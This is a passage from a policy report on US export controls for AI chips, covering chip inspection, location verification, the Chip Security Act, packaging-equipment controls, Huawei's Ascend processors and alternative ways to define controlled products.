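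The codes are more useful when combined with prices and weights. A small parcel of "controllers" worth $4,000 each deserves a closer look. A smuggler can declare a lower value, but then risks a mismatch with the invoice or the insurance.

### X-rays, teardowns and speed tests

An X-ray can reveal the layout of a package without damaging it. Silicon lets most X-rays through, while solder and copper block more of them, so the image shows the patterns of metal contacts under the dies. An examiner can often use these patterns to work out the number of dies and roughly how large each one is. A simple image takes minutes, but a three-dimensional scan takes longer, and a thick metal lid can obscure the details. The X-ray does not show how fast a die computes or whether a manufacturer has disabled it.

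A teardown gives much better evidence. Technicians remove the lid, separate or dissolve the materials around the dies, and photograph the circuits. With an electron microscope, they can see whether the transistors are planar, which an inspector needs to know to check the performance density. This kind of work exposed TSMC's dies in Huawei's processor. A teardown requires a specialist laboratory and destroys the sample, so nobody would do it for a whole shipment.

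Suppose 5% of the 6,000 packages in the example secretly contain an extra die. If inspectors tear down ten packages at random, they have a 60% chance of missing all the altered ones. If they X-ray 100 instead, the chance falls to 0.6%. Inspectors could therefore X-ray a large sample and tear down only the packages that look unusual.

A laboratory can also run the processor and measure its speed, as the January 2026 policy for sales to China requires. The test reveals exaggerated or understated claims about the chip as delivered. If software limits the speed, however, the laboratory may measure only the limited rate. A teardown could reveal the extra circuits, but it may be hard to tell from photographs whether someone could switch them back on.

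### Test records

Chip companies already keep records that can help an investigator follow individual dies. Before cutting a wafer, technicians map which dies work. Many designers also store an identification number on each die, often along with the die's wafer and its position on that wafer. If the OSAT records these numbers during assembly, an investigator can trace the dies in a package back to their positions on specific wafers.

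The records can also be used to count dies. The 49 wafers in the example contain 14,700 dies, of which about 12,054 work. The 6,000 packages use 12,000, so about 54 working dies should be left over, or fewer if some broke during assembly. If hundreds of working dies are missing from the OSAT's records, someone should explain where they went.

A dishonest company could hide working dies by reporting them as scrap. If it reported a yield of 80% instead of 82%, it could conceal 294 working dies, enough for 147 packages. Comparing the OSAT's figures with the foundry's wafer maps would make this harder, but only if different companies did the tests. Investigators may also need help from a foreign government to obtain the records.

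### Location checks

US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in some chip shipments they thought likely to go to China, according to two people cited in *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a news agency report carried by Harapan Daily. The trackers can help build a criminal case, but officials use them only for selected shipments under investigation. A tracker shows where a box or server went, but not which dies are inside it.

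Several researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to verify where they are. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from a Washington research institute, suggested that regulators could use location data to find missing chips and decide where to investigate. GPS is unsuitable because its signals are too weak inside data centres and easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual proposal is for a trusted server at a known location to "ping" the chip.

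The server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a processor is meant to be in Malaysia and the server is in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away and cannot be in Hong Kong. A slow reply is less informative because it could come from a distant chip or a congested network. The method also works poorly near a border, where permitted and prohibited locations may be only a few kilometres apart.

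An attacker could get round the location check by extracting the key from the chip. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to answer while the processor was in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying the processor by measurable features of its hardware instead. Their method recognised processors with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

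CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, found pings followed by physical inspections to be the most robust and practical approach. It rated pings above video inspections and having owners mail chips in for checking. The study judged the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expected the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warned that supporters had given too little attention to the shortcomings. It also recommended making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, which is especially useful for a product that changes hands often.

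### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require security mechanisms for products classified under 3A090 and 4A090 and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could accept periodic inspections instead of pings, and objects that operators could prepare for inspections held on a regular schedule. This is a fair concern, since a data centre could borrow processors for the day to replace missing ones. The bill does not require remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support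 of the bill, quotes a clause against reading the bill as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

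Congressional leaders have put chip tracking into the annual defence bill. The bill would require exported data-centre AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion (Busan Ilbo, 2026, *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외*). The last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text came out on 8 December, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). As of 9 December, the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature to become law.

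### Whether the identity belongs to the die or the package

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill does not match how companies build and move chips. Chiplets are a good example because a loose die has no power or network connection and so cannot respond to a ping. The 49 wafers in the example could go missing between Taiwan and Malaysia without any location check detecting the loss. If the requirement covers only products in 3A090 and 4A090, as in the original bill, it would not apply to those dies anyway.

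Once the dies are in a package, the requirement applies to the package or the server, but the secret key has to be stored on a particular die. In a processor like the MI300X, a designer might put it on one of the lower dies, which handle the connections to the outside. The key would then identify that lower die but not the compute dies above it. In Nvidia's B200, a single key could serve as the identifier for both compute dies.

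This matters mainly before assembly, when a company can still choose which dies to combine, since the dies in a finished package are hard to separate. A designer could give every compute die its own key and have the packaging company record which keys belong together. A ping could then confirm that all the expected dies were present, but regulators would still depend on the packaging company to account for the dies that never went into a package.

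## Controls on packaging tools, and how far packaging makes up for weaker dies

A licence requirement for finished processors does not affect dies that a Chinese foundry makes and a Chinese packaging company joins. To slow that work, Washington has to control the machines, software and materials that those companies buy abroad. Most of its equipment controls cover die manufacturing, but BIS added a few for packaging in December 2024.

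### Equipment and software on the control list

HBM stacks and silicon interposers depend on through-silicon vias. To make these vias, one machine etches deep, narrow holes into a wafer, and others line the holes and fill them with copper. A grinder then thins the wafer from the back, and a final "reveal etch" removes the last of the silicon over the copper.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put machines for both etching steps on the control list. ECCN 3B001.c.4 covers machines that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with less than 2% variation. ECCN 3B001.c.3 covers reveal etchers that detect when to stop and can correct for uneven grinding. Exporting either type to Macau or a D:5 country requires a licence. CSIS describes the etched holes, or vias, as fundamental to HBM, and says BIS was trying to avoid blocking sales of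 via equipment for older chips.

Entry c.4 covers only machines that meet all its conditions. At 7 micrometres a minute, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. A machine limited to 6 micrometres a minute takes a little over eight, and the entry does not cover it. BIS chose speed and uniformity because high-volume production depends on them, but a plant with enough money and floor space can buy more of the slower machines.

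The same rule created ECCN 3D992.b for software used to design packages with several dies. It covers only programs that both handle complex three-dimensional layouts and simulate how signals degrade and interfere with each other. BIS also confirmed that a licence key has the same classification as the software it unlocks. A supplier may therefore need an American licence to renew the key for a Chinese designer that already has a controlled program.

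### Bonders, substrates and testing

The new entries do not list bonders, the machines that attach dies to each other or to an interposer. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of hybrid bonders. Some die bonders fall under ECCN 3B991, an older entry for general chipmaking equipment, and much test equipment falls under 3B992. BIS controls both entries only for anti-terrorism reasons, so most Chinese buyers can get these machines without a licence.

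The rules are stricter for companies that BIS has marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List because of their part in advanced chipmaking. For sales to these companies, the foreign direct product rule can cover machines in ECCNs 3B991 and 3B992, depending on where the seller is based. A Singaporean company needs an American licence to ship a 3B991 bonder from Singapore to a Footnote 5 company. For sellers based in the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other favoured countries, the rule covers only the more sensitive machines in ECCN 3B993, so it does not require a Dutch company to get a licence to ship the same bonder from a plant in Malaysia.

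Package substrates are materials, so the equipment entries do not cover them. Packaging is also largely outside the end-use controls. An exporter generally needs a licence for anything it knowingly sends to a Chinese factory that makes advanced dies, but in 2023 BIS excluded from this rule packaging and testing that do not change a die's technology level. A Chinese packaging company that is not on the Entity List can therefore buy most of its equipment legally.

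### Machines that also serve phones and cars

Manufacturers use deep silicon etching to make motion sensors for phones and cars, and hybrid bonding to make camera sensors and some flash memory. A control on all machines for these processes would affect many products unrelated to AI.

When a foundry orders equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can compare the order with the chips the foundry makes. An order for advanced equipment from a factory that makes only older chips is one of its red flags. Packaging plants have no comparable technology level, and the same bonder can join camera sensors one week and AI dies the next. In BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a commenter worried that Chinese foundries would resell machines to military producers, and BIS replied that suppliers usually have staff on site. Those staff might well notice a missing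 machine, but they are less likely to know what each package is for.

A limit on how finely a bonder can connect dies would not separate AI chips from phone chips either. Huawei's most advanced known stacking is in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which is the first chip to use a design method Huawei calls LogicFolding, according to *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026). *Huawei Reveals Hybrid Bonding Process For The Kirin 2026’s 3D Stacking Design* (Sohail, 2026) reports that Huawei has also published a paper on the hybrid bonding involved.

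The Ascend 910C, an AI processor, has a much cruder link between its two compute dies. Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow put the link's bandwidth at 540 gigabytes per second, against 10,000 in Nvidia's B200. A rule aimed at fine connections would therefore cover the machines used to package the phone chip but could miss the ones that join the AI processor's dies.

### Dutch and Japanese controls, and the MATCH Act

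Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The Netherlands introduced controls that September, mainly on certain deposition machines and on the more advanced immersion lithography machines from ASML. It extended them to two older ASML models in 2024 and to more measuring equipment in 2025. Both countries focused mainly on how companies make dies rather than how they join them.

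The MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would press allies to tighten their own controls. The US government would have 150 days to assess whether they had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing equipment, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to equipment from those countries.

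The Dutch government objects to Washington making this decision for it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and have an interest in reporting a quarrel among American allies, but these are public statements by named officials.

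*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July lawmakers moved three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that this had made the MATCH Act much more likely to pass. The Busan Ilbo reports that the defence bill exempts Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants in China. The bill had not become law by 9 December.

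Even if allies matched the American list exactly, they would add via etchers but not hybrid bonders, which the list does not name. The bill could affect AI processors more through memory. It might slow Chinese memory makers' technical progress and expansion, according to an analysis cited by 고 (2026) in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*.

### Packaging capacity in China

Chinese companies have packaged advanced processors for years. Tongfu Microelectronics bought a controlling stake in AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang in 2016 and still packages many AMD processors. SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, specialises in silicon interposers. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020, but according to its 2025 listing prospectus, it had about 85% of mainland China's revenue from this kind of packaging.

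*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, also lists side-by-side and stacked packaging for high-performance computing among China's advances. It credits a company it calls Jiangsu Changjing, probably JCET, but gives no production volume. An analyst in the article names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and does not mention packaging.

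A shortage of packaging lines is unlikely to explain Huawei's low output, because Huawei needs only a small fraction of the capacity TSMC has. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 Ascend 910Cs and 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, all with HBM. If each 910C needs two interposers of 1,300 square millimetres and each 950DT needs one, and about 36 fit on a wafer, the year's production would take roughly 33,000 interposer wafers, or fewer than 3,000 a month before losses. By comparison, analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

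### The Ascend 910C and its successors

The 910C contains two compute dies of about 665 square millimetres each, made on a 7-nanometre process. Huawei obtained many of them from TSMC through Sophgo, and SMIC makes others. The table gives peak specifications from Huawei and Nvidia, with the speeds converted to TPP.

| | Process | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
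| Ascend 910C | 7 nm | 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 | On sale since 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | Not stated | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | Current model |
| Ascend 960DT | Not stated | 16,000 | 288 | 9.6 | Planned for early 2027 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4NP | 36,000 | 192 | 8.0 | On sale since 2024 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3 nm | 140,000 | 288 | 22 | Announced in January 2026 |

Huawei's newer 950DT is weaker than the 910C by TPP, the American measure, although it supports 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that the 910C lacks, which makes it faster for some AI models. Stockpiled TSMC dies may be one reason the 910C looks so strong.

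Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's B200 on memory bandwidth than on total processing performance (TPP). The 910C has a third of the B200's TPP but two-fifths of its memory bandwidth. The planned 960DT would have less than half the B200's TPP but 20% more memory bandwidth. Packaging helps explain the difference, because a designer can add memory stacks beside a die without improving the die.

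Huawei's 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and its sister chip for processing prompts is due in the third quarter, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). The 960DT's memory figures also come from Huawei, as reported in ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

Huawei now promises that its prompt chip, the 960PR, will have twice the 4-bit speed previously expected, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Its 2025 plan gave 4 quadrillion operations per second, so the new figure would mean a TPP of about 32,000, close to the B200's and a large jump from 8,000 in one generation. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of Huawei's numbers still lack a datasheet.

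In 2025 Huawei and SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek's R1 language model on the 910C and generated about 1,900 tokens a second per processor, close to what DeepSeek had reported for Nvidia's H800. The companies ran the test themselves, on a task that suits a chip with plenty of memory bandwidth. They spread the model over 320 dies in 160 packages and treated each die as a separate processor, so the result reflects Huawei's network and software more than the benefit of putting two dies in one package.

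Training models is a harder test than running them. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to run the finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

### What the folded phone chip shows

Huawei's LogicFolding splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face or in layers, so signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei says the Kirin 9050 Pro has 55% more transistors per square millimetre than a flat chip on the same process. It also claims to have cut the power use of the chip's AI unit by 66%, according to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026).

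Stacked logic is harder to cool because the lower die has no direct path to the cooler. Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, addressed this problem in a September paper described by Zhou (2026) in *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*. She argued that stacking reduces heat by shortening the wires, since moving signals along them now takes much of a chip's power. According to her data, the folded chip runs cooler than its flat predecessor.

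A teardown makes Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro look less radical. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) reports that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) compares the design to AMD's V-Cache and calls the results impressive. The chip is good evidence that Huawei can get hybrid bonding for a commercial product, but weaker evidence that it could stack two hot compute dies in an AI processor that uses hundreds of watts.

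The density gain also depends on how one measures area. Huawei fits more transistors into the same footprint, but the foundry still has to make both dies, and the American formula for performance density counts the area of both.

### Stacking 14-nanometre logic on memory

Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, proposed a different use of stacking in November 2025. A foundry would make the logic on a 14-nanometre process, which China can run without the most advanced lithography machines. A packaging company would then use hybrid bonding to join the logic to DRAM made on an 18-nanometre process. Wei claimed such a processor could rival Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips, and gave figures of 120 trillion operations per second at 60 watts.

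| | Trillion operations per second | Power (watts) | Operations per watt (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed 14-nanometre stack | 120 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia V100 (12 nm, 2017) | 125 | 300 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia H100 (4 nm class, 2022) | 989 | 700 | 1.4 |

The Nvidia figures are for 16-bit numbers. If Wei's figure is too, the stack would be more efficient than an H100, but a buyer would need eight stacks to match one H100's speed. The stack's speed is believable, since Nvidia reached it in 2017 on a similar process, but the power figure is much harder to accept.

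Bringing the memory closer cannot account for the full power saving. Reading HBM takes roughly 5 picojoules per bit, so reading at the V100's 900 gigabytes per second takes about 36 watts. Even if stacking eliminated all of that, the processor would still use more than 260 watts. The designers would have to save the rest in the arithmetic circuits and wiring, or by calculating with numbers that have fewer bits.

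Capacity is another problem. In 2022 engineers from Alibaba and Chinese partners presented a working chip of this type for recommendation systems, with 55-nanometre logic bonded to 25-nanometre DRAM. Its DRAM stored 64 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, a memory layer the size of an 800-square-millimetre die holds 6.4 gigabytes, so matching the 910C's 128 gigabytes would take 20 layers. An 18-nanometre process might halve the number of layers. No one has publicly shown a 14-nanometre stack that performs as Wei described.

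Older processes also need far more silicon. Lorenz, speaking to Yoshida, estimated that an H100 equivalent from SMIC would need 3,000 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so this implies a density of 27 million per square millimetre, which is typical of a 14- or 16-nanometre process. At the density of Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100, the same number of transistors would take about 1,220 square millimetres, or two ordinary dies. Chiplets therefore make an H100-sized design practical at 7 nanometres, but at 14 nanometres it would need at least four maximum-size dies.

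### How much packaging can make up for

According to The Straits Times, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan argues that Huawei is catching up at the level of whole systems by putting several dies in a package, designing each rack as a unit, and improving its networks and software. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, supports this view. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 two-die packages.

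| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 768 | 144 | 5.3 |
| Compute silicon (mm²) | about 511,000 | about 115,000 | 4.4 |
| 16-bit operations per second (quadrillion) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |

Huawei's system has a higher rated speed, but for the same amount of computing it uses 2.3 times the power and about 2.7 times the silicon. China can probably supply the power, because it has been adding generating capacity quickly. But most of the gain comes from connecting hundreds of packages. Packaging itself only halved the number needed, from 768 to 384.

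The silicon is harder to replace. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that about 40% of the AI dies SMIC made for Huawei worked. A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, so it yields 32 working ones, enough for 16 Ascend 910Cs. CSIS estimated that about three-quarters of 910Cs survive packaging, which leaves 12. Their combined TPP is 144,000, the same as four B200s. A TSMC wafer provides enough dies for 13 B200s before assembly losses, according to the yield formula used earlier for an 800-square-millimetre die.

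Joining dies does not increase their combined computing power. A million 910C dies have a combined TPP of about 6 billion whether Huawei packages them singly or in pairs, and it loses some of them in assembly. Besides the 910Cs and 950DTs, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, which have the same compute die as the 950DT and so the same TPP of 8,000. All three models together have a TPP of about 13.7 billion, equal to about 380,000 B200s. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had already shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, which is three million packages because it was then counting each die as a GPU.

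Market evidence also suggests a shortage of components. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supply. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, equal to half of Epoch's estimate for 2026. According to Peddie, Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand.

The evidence for now supports the view that dies and memory are tighter limits than packaging. Packaging lets Huawei build a better product from the dies it has, and better links would make the 910C easier to program, but neither gives it more working dies. Packaging would matter more if SMIC's output and yield rose, because Huawei could then use four or more dies in each processor.

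Via etchers are probably the most important of the packaging machines, mainly because of memory. The eight HBM stacks in a 910C contain about 7,000 square millimetres of silicon with vias, assuming eight memory dies per stack, compared with about 2,600 in its two interposers. ChangXin will need many more via etchers if it expands HBM production as fast as SemiAnalysis expects. Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA already sell etching equipment.

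## Ways to write the rule, compared

Chinese companies can buy most packaging machines without an American licence, so the controls on AI processors depend mainly on how the rules define the product. A drafter can define it by the single die, the finished package, the board or server, the manufacturing process, the number of transistors, the company that designed the chip, or the total computing power in a data centre. BIS already uses most of these and often combines them.

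### Four products under seven definitions

The table compares data-centre packages of one, two and four example dies with a large phone processor, Xiaomi's XRING O1. The phone chip has a TPP of about 350 and about 24 billion transistors, a count estimated from its area. A car processor with similar figures would get the same results. The die, package and server rows each apply the 3A090 thresholds to the total for that unit. The server holds eight identical packages, and the phone has one processor.

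| Unit | One die | Two dies | Four dies | Phone processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single die | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Finished package | Escapes | Caught | Caught | Escapes |
| Server | Caught | Caught | Caught | Escapes |
| Process (16/14 nm or below, or non-planar) | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Transistor total (limit of 30 billion) | Escapes | Caught | Caught | Escapes |
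| Designer's identity | Depends on designer | Depends on designer | Depends on designer | Depends on designer |
| Data-centre total of 12,000,000 TPP, counting every chip | Caught above 10,000 packages | Caught above 5,000 | Caught above 2,500 | Caught above about 34,000 |

If BIS measured each die separately, a packaging company could keep adding dies to a package without ever reaching a threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help much. The cheapest chiplets in the model by Graening and colleagues measure 40 to 80 square millimetres, which gives them a TPP of 240 to 480 at the example die's density. The phone processor is in the middle of that range, so a per-die limit low enough to catch these chiplets would also catch the phone.

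A limit on a server's total TPP would catch eight one-die packages, which now fall outside 4A090 despite a combined TPP of 9,600. But then BIS would have to decide whether the product is a board, a server or a rack. A buyer could also divide the same packages among more boxes and connect them with cables.

The process test treats all four products alike, so it is useful only if companies have a way to show that a chip is harmless. The designer test depends only on who designed the chip, so TSMC must presume that Xiaomi's phone processor is a data-centre chip but can accept a datasheet from MediaTek for a chip with four times the computing power.

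### Who can check what

A definition also has to suit the company that applies it.

| Unit | Who checks | What that company can confirm | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single die | Foundry | Area and process | Speed, and which dies will join it |
| Finished package | OSAT or exporter | Number and size of dies | Speed, unless it can run a test |
| Server | Server maker | Number and model of packages | Datasheets, and how the buyer will link the servers |
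| Process | Foundry | The process it used | Nothing |
| Transistor total | Foundry and OSAT | Die area, process density and number of dies | Plans for any dies it ships loose |
| Designer's identity | Foundry or OSAT | Registered address and declared owners | That no one else controls the company |
| Data-centre total | Operator and its suppliers | Number of processors and who pays for them | Who is behind the customer, and what it runs |

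The number of dies in a package is easy to confirm once the package exists, but the foundry has to ship the wafers before then. An OSAT that signs a statement before it receives the dies can therefore vouch only for the planned package. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) raised this problem in its comments on the foundry rule and asked BIS to drop the advance statement when a foundry ships to an approved OSAT. That seems reasonable, since the OSAT has to overcome the presumption again when it ships the finished product, but BIS would lose a written record of how many dies the customer originally planned to use.

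The association also wanted BIS to approve only companies that design or package chips, because a company that just tests them cannot validate the transistor count. It proposed letting an approved company vouch for its own packaging plant in a D:5 country, arguing that foreign competitors would otherwise take the work. This proposal was less persuasive, because the staff of an American-owned plant in China could face the same pressure to give false information that led BIS to exclude Chinese companies.

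TPP is a poor measure for manufacturers. In comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) pointed out that foundries and OSATs cannot calculate TPP if BIS forbids them to rely on an unapproved designer's specifications. They can estimate a chip's transistor count without the designer's help, which is the main advantage of using transistor count instead.

### The 12,000,000 TPP control

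A data-centre total measures computing power at the place of use. The control that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered items anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to such a data centre.

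According to Morrison Foerster, the covered items are everything in 3A090 except HBM, everything in 4A090, the related ".z" entries, and associated software and technology. The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security also counts indirect access, so renting through a reseller does not avoid the control. It reviews licence applications case by case.

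The limit is a sum, so it does not depend on how a designer divides the silicon. Ten thousand example dies have the same total as 5,000 two-die packages. But which items the control covers depends on 3A090, where the division matters a great deal.

| Processor | TPP | Most that fit within 12,000,000 | Covered item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package with one example die | 1,200 | 10,000 | No |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 | No |
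| Package with two example dies | 2,400 | 5,000 | Yes |
| Package with four example dies | 4,800 | 2,500 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | Yes |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | Yes |

A data centre filled only with H20s or one-die packages needs no licence under this control, however many it has. It is less clear how the control applies to a mixed data centre. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 4,000 two-die packages, with a total TPP of 9,600,000, and 3,000 one-die packages, with a total TPP of 3,600,000. If every chip counts, the sum is 13,200,000 and the two-die packages need a licence. If only covered items count, the sum is 9,600,000, which is well below the limit.

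Counting every processor suits the purpose of the control, since BIS wants to limit computing power and small processors add to it. In practice, though, ordinary server processors have a TPP too, so an operator would have to find figures for every chip in the building. Morrison Foerster describe the test as access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which fits either reading, and name the threshold and the method of adding up TPP as key issues for industry comments. Until BIS decides, a cautious operator would count all its AI processors and leave out the ordinary ones.

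BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, arguing that they do not pose the same threat to national security. That is plausible, but recommender systems can run on the same processors as language models. A social media company could rent a cluster, use it for recommendations by day and train a language model on it at night. The cluster's operator knows who the customer is and how many processors it rents, but may not be able to see what the customer runs on them.

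Customers can still get around the limit on a larger scale by dividing the computing power between operators. A Chinese company could rent 12,000,000 TPP from each of two unrelated operators. Their data centres would probably not count as linked unless the customer connected them closely enough to work as one system, and the operators might not know about each other.

It makes more sense to count computing power at the data centre than along the supply chain. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped many countries at 790 million TPP each. The association calculated that chips with a TPP of 0.9 million could be counted as 2.7 million in total, because each country they passed through would count them again. The order that went from Taiwan through Malaysia and Thailand to Japan has a TPP of 14.4 million. If it were counted on arrival in Malaysia, Thailand and Japan, the total would be 43.2 million.

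### Bright lines or judgement

The association asked for controls that are "simple and straightforward" to comply with and enforce. BIS made a similar argument for its transistor limit. With a fixed number, an exporter can check before shipping whether it needs a licence, but a designer can also design a chip to fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20.

A flexible test lets officials respond to such products. BIS restricted the H20 with an individual notice and relies on the words "dominant function" to deal with memory attached to decoy processors. Both approaches leave exporters uncertain, and small companies without specialist lawyers will find that hardest to manage. For chiplets, a fixed number works best when it applies to the whole package, and BIS needs some room for judgement about loose dies.

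For example, the association proposed excluding chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors from the foundry presumption, as it considered them unlikely to be used to train AI models. On the example process, a die just under that limit would measure about 111 square millimetres and have a TPP of about 670. Eight of them in one package would have a combined TPP of about 5,300, above the strictest threshold in 3A090.

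The association offered a narrower version in case BIS was concerned about such combinations. It would exempt only chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a die-to-die connection. This version is much better, because dies that cannot exchange data quickly are of little use in a multi-die AI processor. The foundry might need the designer's permission to look for such a connection in the layout file.

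Another proposal concerns multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that these carry little risk because each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry cuts the wafer. That is true, but a packaging company (OSAT) can still raise the total count by putting four of these dies in one package.

A stronger argument is that the quantities are small. The association suggested a limit of 600 loose dies or ten wafers per customer in each production run. Six hundred of the example dies would make 150 four-die packages with a total TPP of 720,000, or 6% of the data-centre limit. Ten full wafers would hold about 3,000 dies, so BIS would do better to adopt only the limit on dies.

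The association also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. These do no computing but help the foundry etch and polish the wafer evenly. Leaving them out would be fair, but it would help only companies that count transistors in the layout file, because the simpler estimate from die area is the same whatever the transistors do.

### Over-inclusion or evasion

SemiAnalysis took the opposite position from the association on Biren. It wanted BIS to restrict the one-die BR104 as well as the two-die BR100, because someone might turn the smaller product into the larger one. If a regulator applied this reasoning to every die with a fast link, it would stop more evasion but also restrict many products that nobody intends to combine.

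BIS could take a middle course and classify a loose die by the largest package its design supports. If the example die has links for up to four dies, its TPP would be 4,800 when shipped loose and 1,200 in a finished one-die package. A buyer who planned to use the dies singly could show BIS the package design and ask for a licence.

A rule based on what a design supports would close the gap for trading companies, which the foundry presumption does not bind. It would also bring the loose dies within the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The main difficulty is proving what a design supports. A datasheet might mention two dies when the hardware could connect four, so BIS would have to examine the links themselves. Some honest designers would also need licences for combinations they never planned to sell.

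Anyone setting up a register of chips also has to choose whether to list packages or dies. CSET's proposal to make a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be would need such a register. A list of packages would be much shorter, but it would not cover dies that go missing before assembly.

### Frequent revision or predictability

When BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, the press expected further updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS has changed the controls on advanced chips every year since.

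*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that BIS can bypass much of the usual rulemaking process by issuing an "interim final" rule. The November 2026 rule took effect before the public could comment on it. Acting quickly helps because advance warning gives buyers time to stock up, as Chinese buyers did with HBM in December 2024.

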